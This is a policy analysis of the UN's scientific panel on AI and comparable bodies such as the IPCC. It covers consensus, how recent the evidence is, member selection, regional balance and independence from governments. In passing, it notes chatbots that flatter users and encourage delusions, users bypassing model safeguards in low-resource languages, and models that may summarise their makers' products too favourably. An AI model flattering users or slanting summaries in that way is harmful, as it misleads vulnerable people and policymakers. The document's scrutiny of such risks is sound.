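Light review is a reasonable way to publish quickly when the subject is a recent event and readers know what kind of text they are reading, but it is riskier for broad conclusions. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a phrase diplomats normally use for joint action by states against threats to peace. This comes close to a policy position, and a few outside reviewers might have asked the members to explain or soften it.

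By 20 November the panel had also published a brief on how countries can build capacity to use AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's network of innovation staff, summarises the panel's brief. The panel found that a country can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models itself, and that systems built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. It made no recommendations as such, but pointed out that test questions written with native speakers let a country check how well a system works in its own language. The brief is much closer to what Uruguay and others had asked for in June.

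In five months, the panel produced a general report, a brief responding quickly to an event, and a brief on a long-standing concern of developing countries. Oweke had warned before the launch that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The first brief serves scientific credibility by following alarming evidence where it led, and the second serves political legitimacy by addressing the needs of countries that build few AI systems.

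### Does the report smooth over disagreement?

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report conceals disagreements it should document. The panel describes its mandate as recording both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The critics say disagreement was inevitable among 40 experts from many fields and regions, and no cause for shame. Yet readers cannot tell which findings nearly all the experts supported and which had only narrow support.

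The critics quote the report's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording is milder, since it says only that no member "is expected to" do so. But it still has the drawback they describe. Because it applies equally to every sentence, a government that dislikes a finding can always suppose that several members disliked it too.

The co-chairs had already partly answered this in June, when they said that every member could have recorded a disagreement and none did. Ressa added that members could challenge any wording or register that they did not support it. These rules do protect members from being overruled in silence, but the lack of recorded disagreement shows only that all 40 were willing to accept the text. Given the deadline, a member who thought a warning was too weak might well have let it pass rather than put a formal objection at the end of the UN's first report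 on AI.

The report describes disputes among other researchers. For example, it explains that economists' forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how widely people will use AI and how many new tasks will appear. But it does not indicate where the panel's own members disagreed. The interim edition of the Safety Report, by contrast, included objections from Ireland's nominee under his name.

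Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's choice of evidence and priorities. They argue that the panel criticises companies for testing their own products but relies on test scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. Their example, an estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing, is not ideal because it comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation, rather than a developer. They have a stronger case when they ask why the panel gives so much prominence to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks. Bengio told the Assembly that the whole panel had chosen the seven themes, most of which concern present uses and harms, but he did not explain how the members decided which findings to emphasise.

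The critics say the panel should publish its method, including how it defines consensus and treats minority views, and describe the strength of the evidence in fixed terms, as the IPCC does. They also want it to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its answers to experts' comments.

The first two would take little extra work. The working groups already have to discuss how strong the evidence is, so attaching a confidence level to each main finding would mostly mean writing down the result. Publishing records of the discussions is more doubtful. A member whose government watches its scientists closely may speak more openly in a private meeting, and detailed records could lead to the bland agreement that the critics want to avoid.

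### Does its definition of AI leave out the people who build it?

The other main criticism concerns the definition of AI near the beginning of the report. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and that work out from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier official definitions and finds that mentions of people have gradually disappeared.

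In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with different degrees of autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The EU restored the word "designed" in its AI Act. The UN panel mentions neither designers nor objectives in its definition, and treats data as a form of "experience" from which systems learn.

Salvaggio argues that such language makes AI seem to come from nowhere. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions, a policymaker who thinks of it as something that perceives and acts may ask how to control it, while one who thinks of it as a product will ask why the company trained it to please its users and who approved its release. Salvaggio links the wording to Bengio's concern about systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect, and claims that warnings about powerful AI are free advertising for the companies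 that sell it.

The report does state elsewhere, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Bengio also told journalists at the launch that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives that society can change. A definition of AI does not have to identify who is responsible for it. The AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in one paragraph and the companies that provide or use it in others, and it places the legal duties on those companies. The claim about advertising concerns the motives and effects of warnings in general, and has no bearing on whether the panel's findings are correct.

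Salvaggio's more practical point about the broad definition is that the report tends to illustrate harms with chatbots and similar systems, and benefits with other kinds of AI. The executive summary does praise AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and systems that help radiologists find breast cancer, while its account of deaths and mental health crises concerns systems that flatter their users. The full report separates general-purpose AI from systems built for one task and stresses that the difference matters. But a health minister who reads only the summary could conclude that a country has to accept the risks of chatbots to get better cancer screening. The panel could prevent that misunderstanding in its next report by stating, for each benefit and harm, which kind of system the evidence is about and who decided how people would use it.

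## How fast can each design deliver, and what does speed cost?

An advisory body can be slow in three ways. It can take a long time to answer a question, publish a report whose evidence is already old, or take years to publish its next report. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others. For example, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers used almost current evidence in their opinion on AI in science, but they had not updated it by December 2026, when that evidence was more than two and a half years old.

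### How old is the evidence?

The time from the evidence cut-off to publication is the lag, and the time between two reports is the interval. If officials consult a report at random moments during the interval, then:

- average age of the newest evidence = lag + half the interval
- maximum age of the newest evidence = lag + the whole interval

The IPCC's Working Group I had a lag of about six months. Most of the proposed timetables put its next report in May 2028, 81 months after the last, so the average age is 6 + 40.5 = 46.5 months and the maximum is 87 months. The Safety Report has a lag of about two months and comes out every twelve months, so its average age is eight months and its maximum is fourteen. A mid-year update with the same lag would reduce these to five and eight months. All figures in the table are in months.

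| Body or schedule | Start of work to publication | Lag | Interval | Average age | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Working Group I | 51 | 6 | 81 | 46.5 | 87 |
| Safety Report | 12 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Safety Report with a mid-year update | 12 for the main report | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| UN AI panel, if its next report appears in May 2027 | Under 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| European Commission's chief scientific advisers | 9 | Under 1 | No update planned | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

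The 2025 Key Updates came too late in the year to achieve the figures in the third row.

An extra month of lag raises the average age of the evidence by a month, while an extra month between reports raises it by only half a month. The IPCC's interval is so long, though, that shortening the lag makes little difference. Governments' comments on the summary and the approval session took about two months of Working Group I's lag, so dropping both would reduce the average age only from 46.5 months to 44.5. If a panel kept the IPCC's lag but published every year, its evidence would be twelve months old on average, four months older than the Safety Report's. A panel could therefore keep government approval and still have fairly recent evidence, provided that governments were willing to go through approval every year. That is hard to imagine, since the IPCC's members have failed for almost three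 years to agree on one timetable.

### What a few months mean in AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish, or 1.7 to 3 doublings a year. Over the Safety Report's average of eight months, that length grows by a factor of 2.2 to 4. At that rate, when an official reads in the report that AI systems reliably complete half-hour tasks, the systems would on average be able to complete tasks of one to two hours. A mid-year update lowers the factor to between 1.6 and 2.4.

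The estimate comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, gives 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. At that rate, the task length would grow tenfold in a year, so the fast end of the UN panel's range is now the better guide.

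The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The estimated task lengths for individual models were much less certain.

However, a tenfold increase in task length does not make AI ten times as useful or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that they had nearly equal difficulty with tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs are messier.

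Naam (2026) compares such benchmarks with data from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that the task length implied by benchmarks at an 80% success rate is 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. The exact ratio is doubtful because his benchmark figures are estimates from another index, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

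Many findings also age far more slowly than test scores. The UN AI panel reports that AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that this prevented blindness because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment. That lesson would still hold if a better model came out next year. Other findings are older than the cut-off suggests. In July 2026 the panel cited results first released in November 2024, in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour ones. The panel handled this well by calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and writers could add a similar note to any figure they expect to move in one direction.

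### Which steps can be shorter?

Evidence ages only during the steps after the cut-off for new evidence. Scoping, choosing authors and most of the drafting happen before then, so speeding them up delivers an answer sooner but doesn't make its evidence more recent at publication. These steps are still worth shortening because little of the time they take improves quality. A body that publishes every year can keep most of its outline and writers, and an advisory network can recruit its experts before anyone asks a question.

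Review is harder to shorten, since a busy scientist needs several weeks to read a long draft properly. But review can overlap with writing, as when the Safety Report's team sends out sections before the full draft is ready. Better software for handling comments would also help. Writers could keep fast-changing figures separate from the argument, in a short table. Reviewers would check the whole text, then the writers would update the table just before publication and one or two outsiders would check it again.

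Governments need advance notice of an approval session and time to consult their ministries, so a panel that wants their approval can't shorten these steps much. It can save time on translation by translating each chapter as soon as the writers finish it, or by translating only the summary into every official language, as the UN AI panel did. Publishing in English first is faster still, but it gives English-speaking delegations more time with the text than the others.

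### Updates, briefs, alerts and living reviews

A short paper on one subject, like the UN AI panel's September 2026 brief, is the simplest way to fill the gap between reports. But a brief updates only its own subject, so a reader with one long report and five briefs has to work out which passages of the report are still correct. Marking the outdated passages in the online version would solve this with little effort.

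Medical researchers have gone further with living reviews, which they revise as new studies appear. The team decides in advance on its question, which kinds of study to include and how often to search. It might then search every month, add the studies that qualify, recalculate the result and publish a numbered version if the conclusion has changed. If each update also took a month to publish, the newest evidence would be six weeks old on average. The World Health Organization used a living guideline for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 its experts advised against remdesivir for hospital patients. In 2022, after more trial results, they reversed that advice for patients with severe disease.

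Living reviews suit drug trials because the trials measure similar outcomes in similar patients. AI researchers test different models in different ways, and averaging a result for an old model with one for its successor makes little sense. A living review could still work for a narrow question, such as whether young people in occupations exposed to AI are losing jobs, where American and Danish data conflict. It would work poorly for an assessment of the whole field, because staff would have to maintain it indefinitely and diplomats need a text that doesn't change while they discuss it. The UN AI panel has promised to update its report "progressively throughout the year" but has so far relied on separate briefs.

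A body can also publish in response to events instead of on a fixed date. The AI Act's qualified alert works this way, but someone first has to notice the danger and persuade a majority of the panel. A numerical trigger would need less judgement. If a body issued a two-page note whenever an important figure had doubled since its last publication, it would publish about two or three notes a year at the rate the UN panel cites, and its latest figure would rarely be off by much more than a factor of two. This depends on somebody measuring the figure, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test every new one.

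### Could AI do some of the work?

The UN AI panel reports that AI assistance can cut the work of screening literature, which means reading titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full, by roughly 60% in some settings. The panel's source is a 2024 article in the *Journal of Dentistry*, so the figure may not apply to a subject with less settled vocabulary. Screening is also only part of the job, so if it takes a fifth of a team's time, a 60% reduction shortens the whole project by 12%.

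In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if the IPCC used AI to find studies, draft the assessment and explain the results. All four of them work on the Seventh Assessment, and one, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of Working Group III. Their scenarios are thought experiments that differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does.

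| Scenario | Trust in AI | Automation | Main difficulty for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | High | Authors mostly check the work of AI agents, and the report loses some of the authority it gets from human experts |
| Superior truth machine | High | Low | Outsiders use AI to produce rival assessments from the same studies |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Low | Strict rules leave authors overloaded and can deprive some of help with English |
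| Public backlash | Low | High | Critics use any sign of AI to discredit the report |

Buck and colleagues mainly argue that the IPCC builds agreement as well as summarising papers. Hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding by arguing over the evidence, and governments then agree on an official version that they rarely dispute in climate negotiations. AI could speed up the summary but weaken the agreement. Any comprehensive policy on AI would also need every member government's consent, so Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to settle on common rules somewhere between a ban and compulsory use.

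They also worry that chatbots explaining the findings could give slightly different answers to two officials who ask about melting permafrost. They acknowledge that the IPCC could offer a tool that finds the relevant paragraph and quotes it word for word, so the problem seems manageable.

For now, AI looks more useful for finding evidence than for weighing it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's latest tests. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models were "borderline" on designing evaluations, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier, so the gap between finding and weighing evidence may not last. A body that assesses AI has another reason to be careful, because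 the companies it assesses make most of the best tools. Their models might summarise studies of their makers' products too favourably, and a team could check for this by comparing summaries from rival companies' models.

### What a faster report loses

When advisory bodies need to work fast, they usually drop outside review first. The UN AI panel's July report apparently had none, and some of its mistakes are easy to find. A sentence about synthetic media making it harder to tell real content from generated content cites a study of how AI models memorise computer code. A claim that groups of AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus cites a 2019 law article on deepfakes and a study of politicians who dismiss true stories as fake. These may be numbering errors, and the claims may well be right. But a policymaker who follows the references will not find the evidence, and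 a specialist with two weeks to read the draft would probably have noticed the mismatches.

Fast reports also depend more on preprints and company documents. Of the first 40 works in the UN AI panel's reference list, which mostly support its opening chapters on capabilities and testing, 11 are listed as preprints and seven are pages or documents from AI companies. Leaving these sources out would make the report less accurate, so marking company sources with asterisks, as the Safety Report does, is a sensible compromise. But the asterisks don't correct for evidence that is slow to arrive. The UN panel notes that research on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-speaking settings, so an early cut-off is likely to miss work from elsewhere.

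Short deadlines are hardest on people with little help. One survey that Buck and colleagues cite found that scientists who are not native English speakers need 91% more time to read a paper in English. In a two-week comment period, they can read about as much as a native speaker reads in one week. A ministry with two officials working on AI is also short of time, and it faces this problem every year if the report is annual. Sending out finished chapters one at a time would help, because those officials could then read forty pages a month instead of a whole report in a fortnight.

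## Who gets a seat, and does a seat give influence?

Governments negotiating the UN AI panel argued about who should nominate its members. According to Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, developing countries wanted governments to have more say, and rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Each side stood to gain from its position. Researchers at famous universities, most of which are in rich countries, do well when members are chosen on merit. A country with few well-known researchers has a better chance if its government can nominate someone.

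### Four ways of choosing experts

Nomination by governments, as for the Safety Report's advisory panel, favours people whom a ministry already knows. A nominee can explain the findings to officials at home, who are then more likely to read them. But the method works badly where nobody in government is looking for candidates. At the IPCC, each country has a focal point, an official or office that passes on calls for authors and sends back names. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), written for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, cites an IPCC study of nominations for the Fourth Assessment. Over 90% of focal points in developed countries nominated authors, but only half of those in developing countries did. Some scientists complained that their focal point did not know the right people or cared more about politics than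 qualifications. Others found a different nominator, such as an international organisation or another country's focal point.

Selection by a bureau favours balanced teams because its members can consider a whole chapter team at once. IPCC rules call for at least one lead author from a developing country on every chapter, and normally two or more. However, the bureau's support staff check each nominee's publication record and institution, which helps people who publish in international journals. A bureau member who knows the region can point out that a hydrologist with six papers may be the leading authority on her country's rivers.

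An open call lets experts apply without their government's approval, so it can reach people no ministry or bureau would have thought of. But it favours those who hear about it in time and are confident enough to apply. Whoever cuts the very long list of applicants to a shortlist also has much of the real power. If an assembly of governments then appoints the members, the members gain a formal mandate, but governments may turn the appointment into a political contest.

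Having a chair choose the team is the quickest method and tends to produce a group that works well together. Bengio picks the Safety Report's writers this way. How varied the team is then depends on whom the chair knows and whose work the chair respects.

### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

The UN General Assembly's resolution set the criteria for membership. Members needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the panel as a whole had to be interdisciplinary, balanced by region and gender, and open to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The June 2025 draft had added "and other nominations", but governments later removed those words. The removal may have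 been a small concession to the developing countries, although the open call let candidates apply without a government's support.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations, it drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or at least 65 for each of the 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men.

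Guterres called the review "independent", and it was independent of governments, but the same three bodies now supply staff to the panel's secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, but screening the candidates goes well beyond that. The UN's published account gives the criteria but no scores, shortlist or reasons for choosing one strong candidate over another.

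The Assembly held a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

### What governments said about the list

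The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The first objection is to the panel's existence, so choosing different members would not have answered it. The second is partly fair. The UN could hardly publish its reasons for rejecting more than 2,500 people, but it could easily have said how reviewers scored applications and how many of the 40 members governments had nominated.

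Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that his close links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. According to the panel's website, he is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Several other members also advise or work for public bodies, including Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding its support from the other 39. Voting on each name would have let governments object to individual candidates, but it would also have encouraged them to bargain over individual scientists.

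The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain asked the members to agree on their procedures and publish them, and raised the subject again in June. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, called for the fair inclusion of developing countries, and Iran said their voice "must be heard". China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and systems) as a "core issue".

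Nine months later, the panel devoted its second thematic brief to capacity-building. According to *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the panel considered data the most reusable investment and the least funded. The brief suggests that a government can affect the panel's agenda by speaking up in the Assembly, even if none of its nationals is a member of the panel. It is not evidence of special Chinese influence, because many other governments had also asked for work on this subject.

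### Where the members come from

*Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The table sorts the 40 members by nationality into the UN's regional groups. It counts the United States, Israel and Türkiye in the Western group, although the United States is formally only an observer there. The last column shows how many seats each region would have if seats matched its share of UN member states.

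| UN region | Panel members | UN member states | Seats in proportion to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 54 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 | 6 |

The Western group has more than twice its proportional share of seats, mostly because Africa and Latin America have less than theirs. Dividing seats by where leading AI researchers work would probably give the Western group even more, so the list looks like a compromise between the two principles.

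Members' nationalities also don't show where they work. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Six members from other countries have posts at American universities, so the limit of two members per nationality restricts American institutions less than it seems to. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most the rules allow. Researchers who have moved abroad can still know their home countries well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But he presumably has better access to computers and journals than most of his colleagues there, and may notice different problems.

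The panel is much less varied by discipline. Judging by the main field in each biography, 32 of the 40 members work in computing, AI or engineering. The other eight are a journalist, a philosopher, two physicists, a physician, an economist, a specialist in AI governance and a researcher on children's rights online. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the economist, Leslie Teo, now leads the development of a language model. The panel has a working group on the economic effects of AI but apparently only one economist, so adding three labour economists might improve it more than adding members from three more countries.

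### What happens after experts take their seats

The IPCC has tried for decades to involve more people from developing countries. In April 2018 it announced that 44% of its Sixth Assessment authors came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37% for the Fifth. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an IPCC author up to 2007.

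Leadership is formally more balanced, since two coordinating lead authors run each chapter, normally one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Hughes and colleagues explain that the two may not have equal influence because the author from the rich country often has government or university money for a research assistant, who can search the literature and keep the reference list in order. The co-leader often has to do this alone, in the evenings after teaching. Some authors from developing countries drop out as the work grows, but their names stay on the chapter, so the published shares overstate how much these countries' authors contributed to the report.

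The same imbalance affects the staff. Each working group has a technical support unit, a team of five to ten people that coordinates the authors and edits the drafts. The co-chair from the developed country has usually hosted the unit at their institution, with money from their government. According to Hughes and colleagues, that institution's scientific vision and research contacts then dominated the report. The IPCC has recently made more effort to provide staff for the other co-chair too.

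Some authors cannot read all the research they are supposed to assess. For the Fourth Assessment, staff in Working Group I persuaded several publishers to give authors free access to journals. In the next cycle, Working Group III could offer only a database and encourage authors to share papers, so some depended on colleagues to send them articles. The UN Environment Programme supported a library service for the Sixth Assessment, but authors still found it awkward to use. When meetings moved online during the pandemic, poor internet connections prevented some people from taking part at all.

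Governments face similar obstacles at plenary meetings. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend, but only around 40 take an active part in making decisions and approving texts. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so poorer countries are not always quiet. A trust fund pays for delegates from developing countries to travel, but they may have to leave early if a meeting overruns. At the 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, for example, a delegate who left on schedule would have missed the final bargaining.

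Most of this evidence comes from interviews, observation and discussions with people who have worked in or studied the IPCC. Hughes and colleagues invited 28 of them to join their study, and 14 did. None of the evidence measures how many sentences an author changed. But the obstacles are specific, and the IPCC's own surveys and reviews had already identified several of them.

Even authors who participate fully may not bring a new point of view. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the people who assessed ways to limit climate change. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, and a small number regularly wrote papers together. The researchers doubted that recruiting from more countries would widen the range of views as much as people assumed. The UN AI panel may have the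 same problem. Its Korean, Latvian and Mexican members, for example, all earned their doctorates in the United States.

The UN AI panel's working arrangements avoid some of these difficulties. Its support staff include three people from the United Nations University who help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on substance, not to a co-chair's home institution, so a member without an assistant can call on the same help as one with a large laboratory. The panel also did most of its work online, which reduces the need for travel money. For in-person meetings, the General Assembly only "encourages" governments and other donors to pay for participants from developing countries.

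Online meetings have drawbacks too. A call that starts at 9 a.m. in Montreal in April starts at 10 p.m. in Tokyo. The editorial group's members were also volunteers, and people with fewer classes to teach could volunteer more easily. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names all the panel's members but does not show who wrote which part. If the panel published the editorial group's membership and attendance by region, outsiders could at least see whether the same few people did most of the work.

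### Does a broad group have to be slower or less expert?

Forty people from 37 countries wrote the UN AI panel's first report in under four months, while the Safety Report's 33 writers spent about a year on its 2026 edition. Recruiting widely does not in itself make a body slow. Oweke attributes the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES to their layers of governments, leadership bodies and experts, each with a formal role. The UN panel also had much less to do than the IPCC. The panel's report apparently had no outside review, and it lists 386 references, some of them more than once, compared with 14,000 for the IPCC's Working Group I. A broad group can write a selective report quickly, but nobody has yet shown that such a group can produce a thoroughly reviewed assessment of the whole field in a few months.

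It is harder to judge how much expertise the panel lost through its limit of two members per nationality. Guterres could appoint only two Americans, and he chose Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a linguist. Both are distinguished, but neither's biography mentions testing the most capable models. But four members work for large American technology companies, and Bengio is the world's most cited computer scientist. The panel may also consult outside experts informally, so it can ask a biological weapons specialist to check two pages without appointing them for three years.

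Broad membership may also weaken the wording, because people with different backgrounds sometimes agree only on a vague sentence. Salvaggio suspects that the panel left designers and developers out of its definition of AI to appear neutral. A narrow group can also write vaguely, but it usually has fewer views to reconcile.

Supporters of broad membership reply that a narrow group overlooks harms that its members never encounter. The UN AI panel gives the example of AI-powered fraud in East Africa, where criminals might target mobile money accounts in local languages. A tester in California who checks whether a model will write a fake email from an American bank could miss this. According to UNIN, the panel found in its second brief that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

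The report's references show one way members bring in such evidence. Its discussion of neglected languages cites a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen and another, co-written by Tuka Alhanai, that tested ways to improve AI models in African languages. Both are members of the panel. Korhonen is Finnish and works at Cambridge, and Alhanai is from the United Arab Emirates and works there. Their field of research mattered more here than their nationality, and a small group that deliberately recruited such specialists could have found the same papers. A body that wants to find overlooked harms should therefore look for people who study them as well as people from the places where they occur.

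The political case for broad membership is stronger. In the IPCC's early years, its first chair, Bert Bolin, explained that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their scientists and policymakers. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Developing countries' participation also affected what the IPCC discussed. At its first session in 1988, Zimbabwe's delegate was among those who wanted the panel to treat climate change as a question of development as well as atmospheric science.

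The vote on the UN AI panel gives qualified support to Bolin's argument. The panel's members have 37 nationalities, and one of those countries, the United States, voted no despite having the maximum of two members. At least 81 of the 117 governments that voted in favour therefore had no national on the list. They still seem to have accepted a process that was open to their citizens and produced a reasonable regional mix.

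### What 40 seats can and cannot represent

The UN has 193 member states, so 156 of them have no national on the panel. They include Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people, as well as every country in Central Asia and every Pacific island state. India and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one member each, although India has roughly 30,000 times as many people. Even if every new panel drew all its members from countries that had never had one, it would take five three-year terms to include every country.

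A larger panel would help less than one might expect. Members do not represent their governments, and a Nigerian computer scientist cannot speak for Nigerian farmers or schoolchildren merely because she shares their nationality. Forty members are enough to include someone who has worked in a country with unreliable electricity or who knows how a model behaves in Yoruba. For anything more specific, the panel has to consult outsiders, as it has promised to do.

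The panel also cannot assess research that nobody has done. It found, for example, that economic studies of AI lean towards large firms and formal work. A member from Uganda may know that most of her neighbours work informally and suspect that AI will affect them differently, but she has few studies to cite. IPCC authors sometimes deal with such gaps by publishing new papers together in time for the final report. That takes years and money, and the AI panel has to report every year. Its members could still describe the missing studies precisely enough for a development bank or research council to fund them.

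Seats match the distribution of AI development even less closely. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, or 88% between them, according to figures in the preliminary report. The two countries have four of the panel's 40 seats. That is reasonable for a body whose findings concern everyone who uses AI or is affected by it. More American or Chinese professors would probably add technical knowledge, but the companies that build the models would still decide which test results the panel could see.

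## How independent are these bodies of the governments that commission them?

Governments appointed the members of the UN AI panel, but no government can tell them what to write. A commissioning body can control up to seven aspects of its advisers' work: the question, the membership, the text, the timetable, the staff, the budget and the renewal of the mandate. Only control of the text lets an official change a finding directly, while the other six work less visibly. A minister who cannot delete a sentence about her country's chip exports may still change the subject of the next report or delay it until after a vote it could have influenced.

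The table rates a body's independence as strong where the experts decide, weak where the commissioning body decides, and partial where they share the decision. It uses the IPCC as its example of an assessment panel and the Safety Report as its example of a short-cycle report. Advisory networks vary too much for one example, so their column covers both the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and the AI Act's panel.

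| Control | Assessment panel | Advisory network | Short-cycle expert report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Weak: governments approve each outline | Weak: the Commission asks most of the questions | Strong: the chair sets the scope within a broad brief | Strong: members chose their themes, though military AI is off limits |
| Membership | Partial: governments nominate, but a bureau of scientists picks the authors | Weak: the Commission appoints the advisers and the panel | Partial: Britain chose the chair, who picks the writers | Partial: anyone could apply, but the UN made the list and governments appointed it |
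| Text | Partial: governments approve the summary, but authors can refuse errors | Strong: the experts adopt their own opinions | Strong: the chair has the final say | Strong: nobody outside the panel approves it |
| Timetable | Weak: governments set the dates by consensus | Weak: the Commission usually sets the deadline | Partial: summits set the main deadline, but the team can add updates | Partial: the annual report has a fixed occasion, but briefs can appear at any time |
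| Staff | Partial: co-chairs direct support units that their governments often pay for | Partial: academies staff the evidence reviews, but officials serve the AI Act's panel | Partial: a British government institute shares the work with Mila | Partial: UN staff support the panel, but the drafters answer to it on content |
| Budget | Weak: governments must agree it | Weak: the EU pays | Weak: it relies mainly on the host government | Weak: it relies on borrowed UN staff and voluntary gifts |
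| Renewal | Strong: a new cycle follows without a new mandate | Partial: the AI Act's panel is permanent, but members' terms last two years | Weak: each new edition needs a willing host | Partial: there is no end date, but the Assembly may reopen the mandate |

The ratings are not worth adding up, because a body that chose its own dates but let ministers edit its findings would hardly be independent. They also leave out some details. For example, the AI Act's panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but the European Commission's *Rules of procedure* (2025) allow this only if the panel's secretariat proposes the rules and agrees to them. The secretariat's officials could therefore block a voting rule that all 60 members wanted.

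### What governments change in IPCC summaries

Most accounts of approval sessions are anecdotes, but *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measured how eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments changed between the drafts that governments received and the final text. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The paper also classified 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or easier to follow. The other 288 came during the session, where delegates cared more about policy relevance and about including their own examples.

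These results are reassuring, but the researchers were judging their own work. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary. Word counts also cannot show whether a text became weaker, because added qualifications can weaken a text while making it longer.

Mach and colleagues found exceptions where the subject was politically sensitive, most clearly in the 2014 summary on ways to limit climate change, which governments approved in Berlin while they were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The draft contained graphs that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Developing countries feared that these would help industrialised countries reopen the argument over who should pay for cutting emissions, according to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*. The summary lost three figures, and its section on international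 cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The graphs stayed in the full report.

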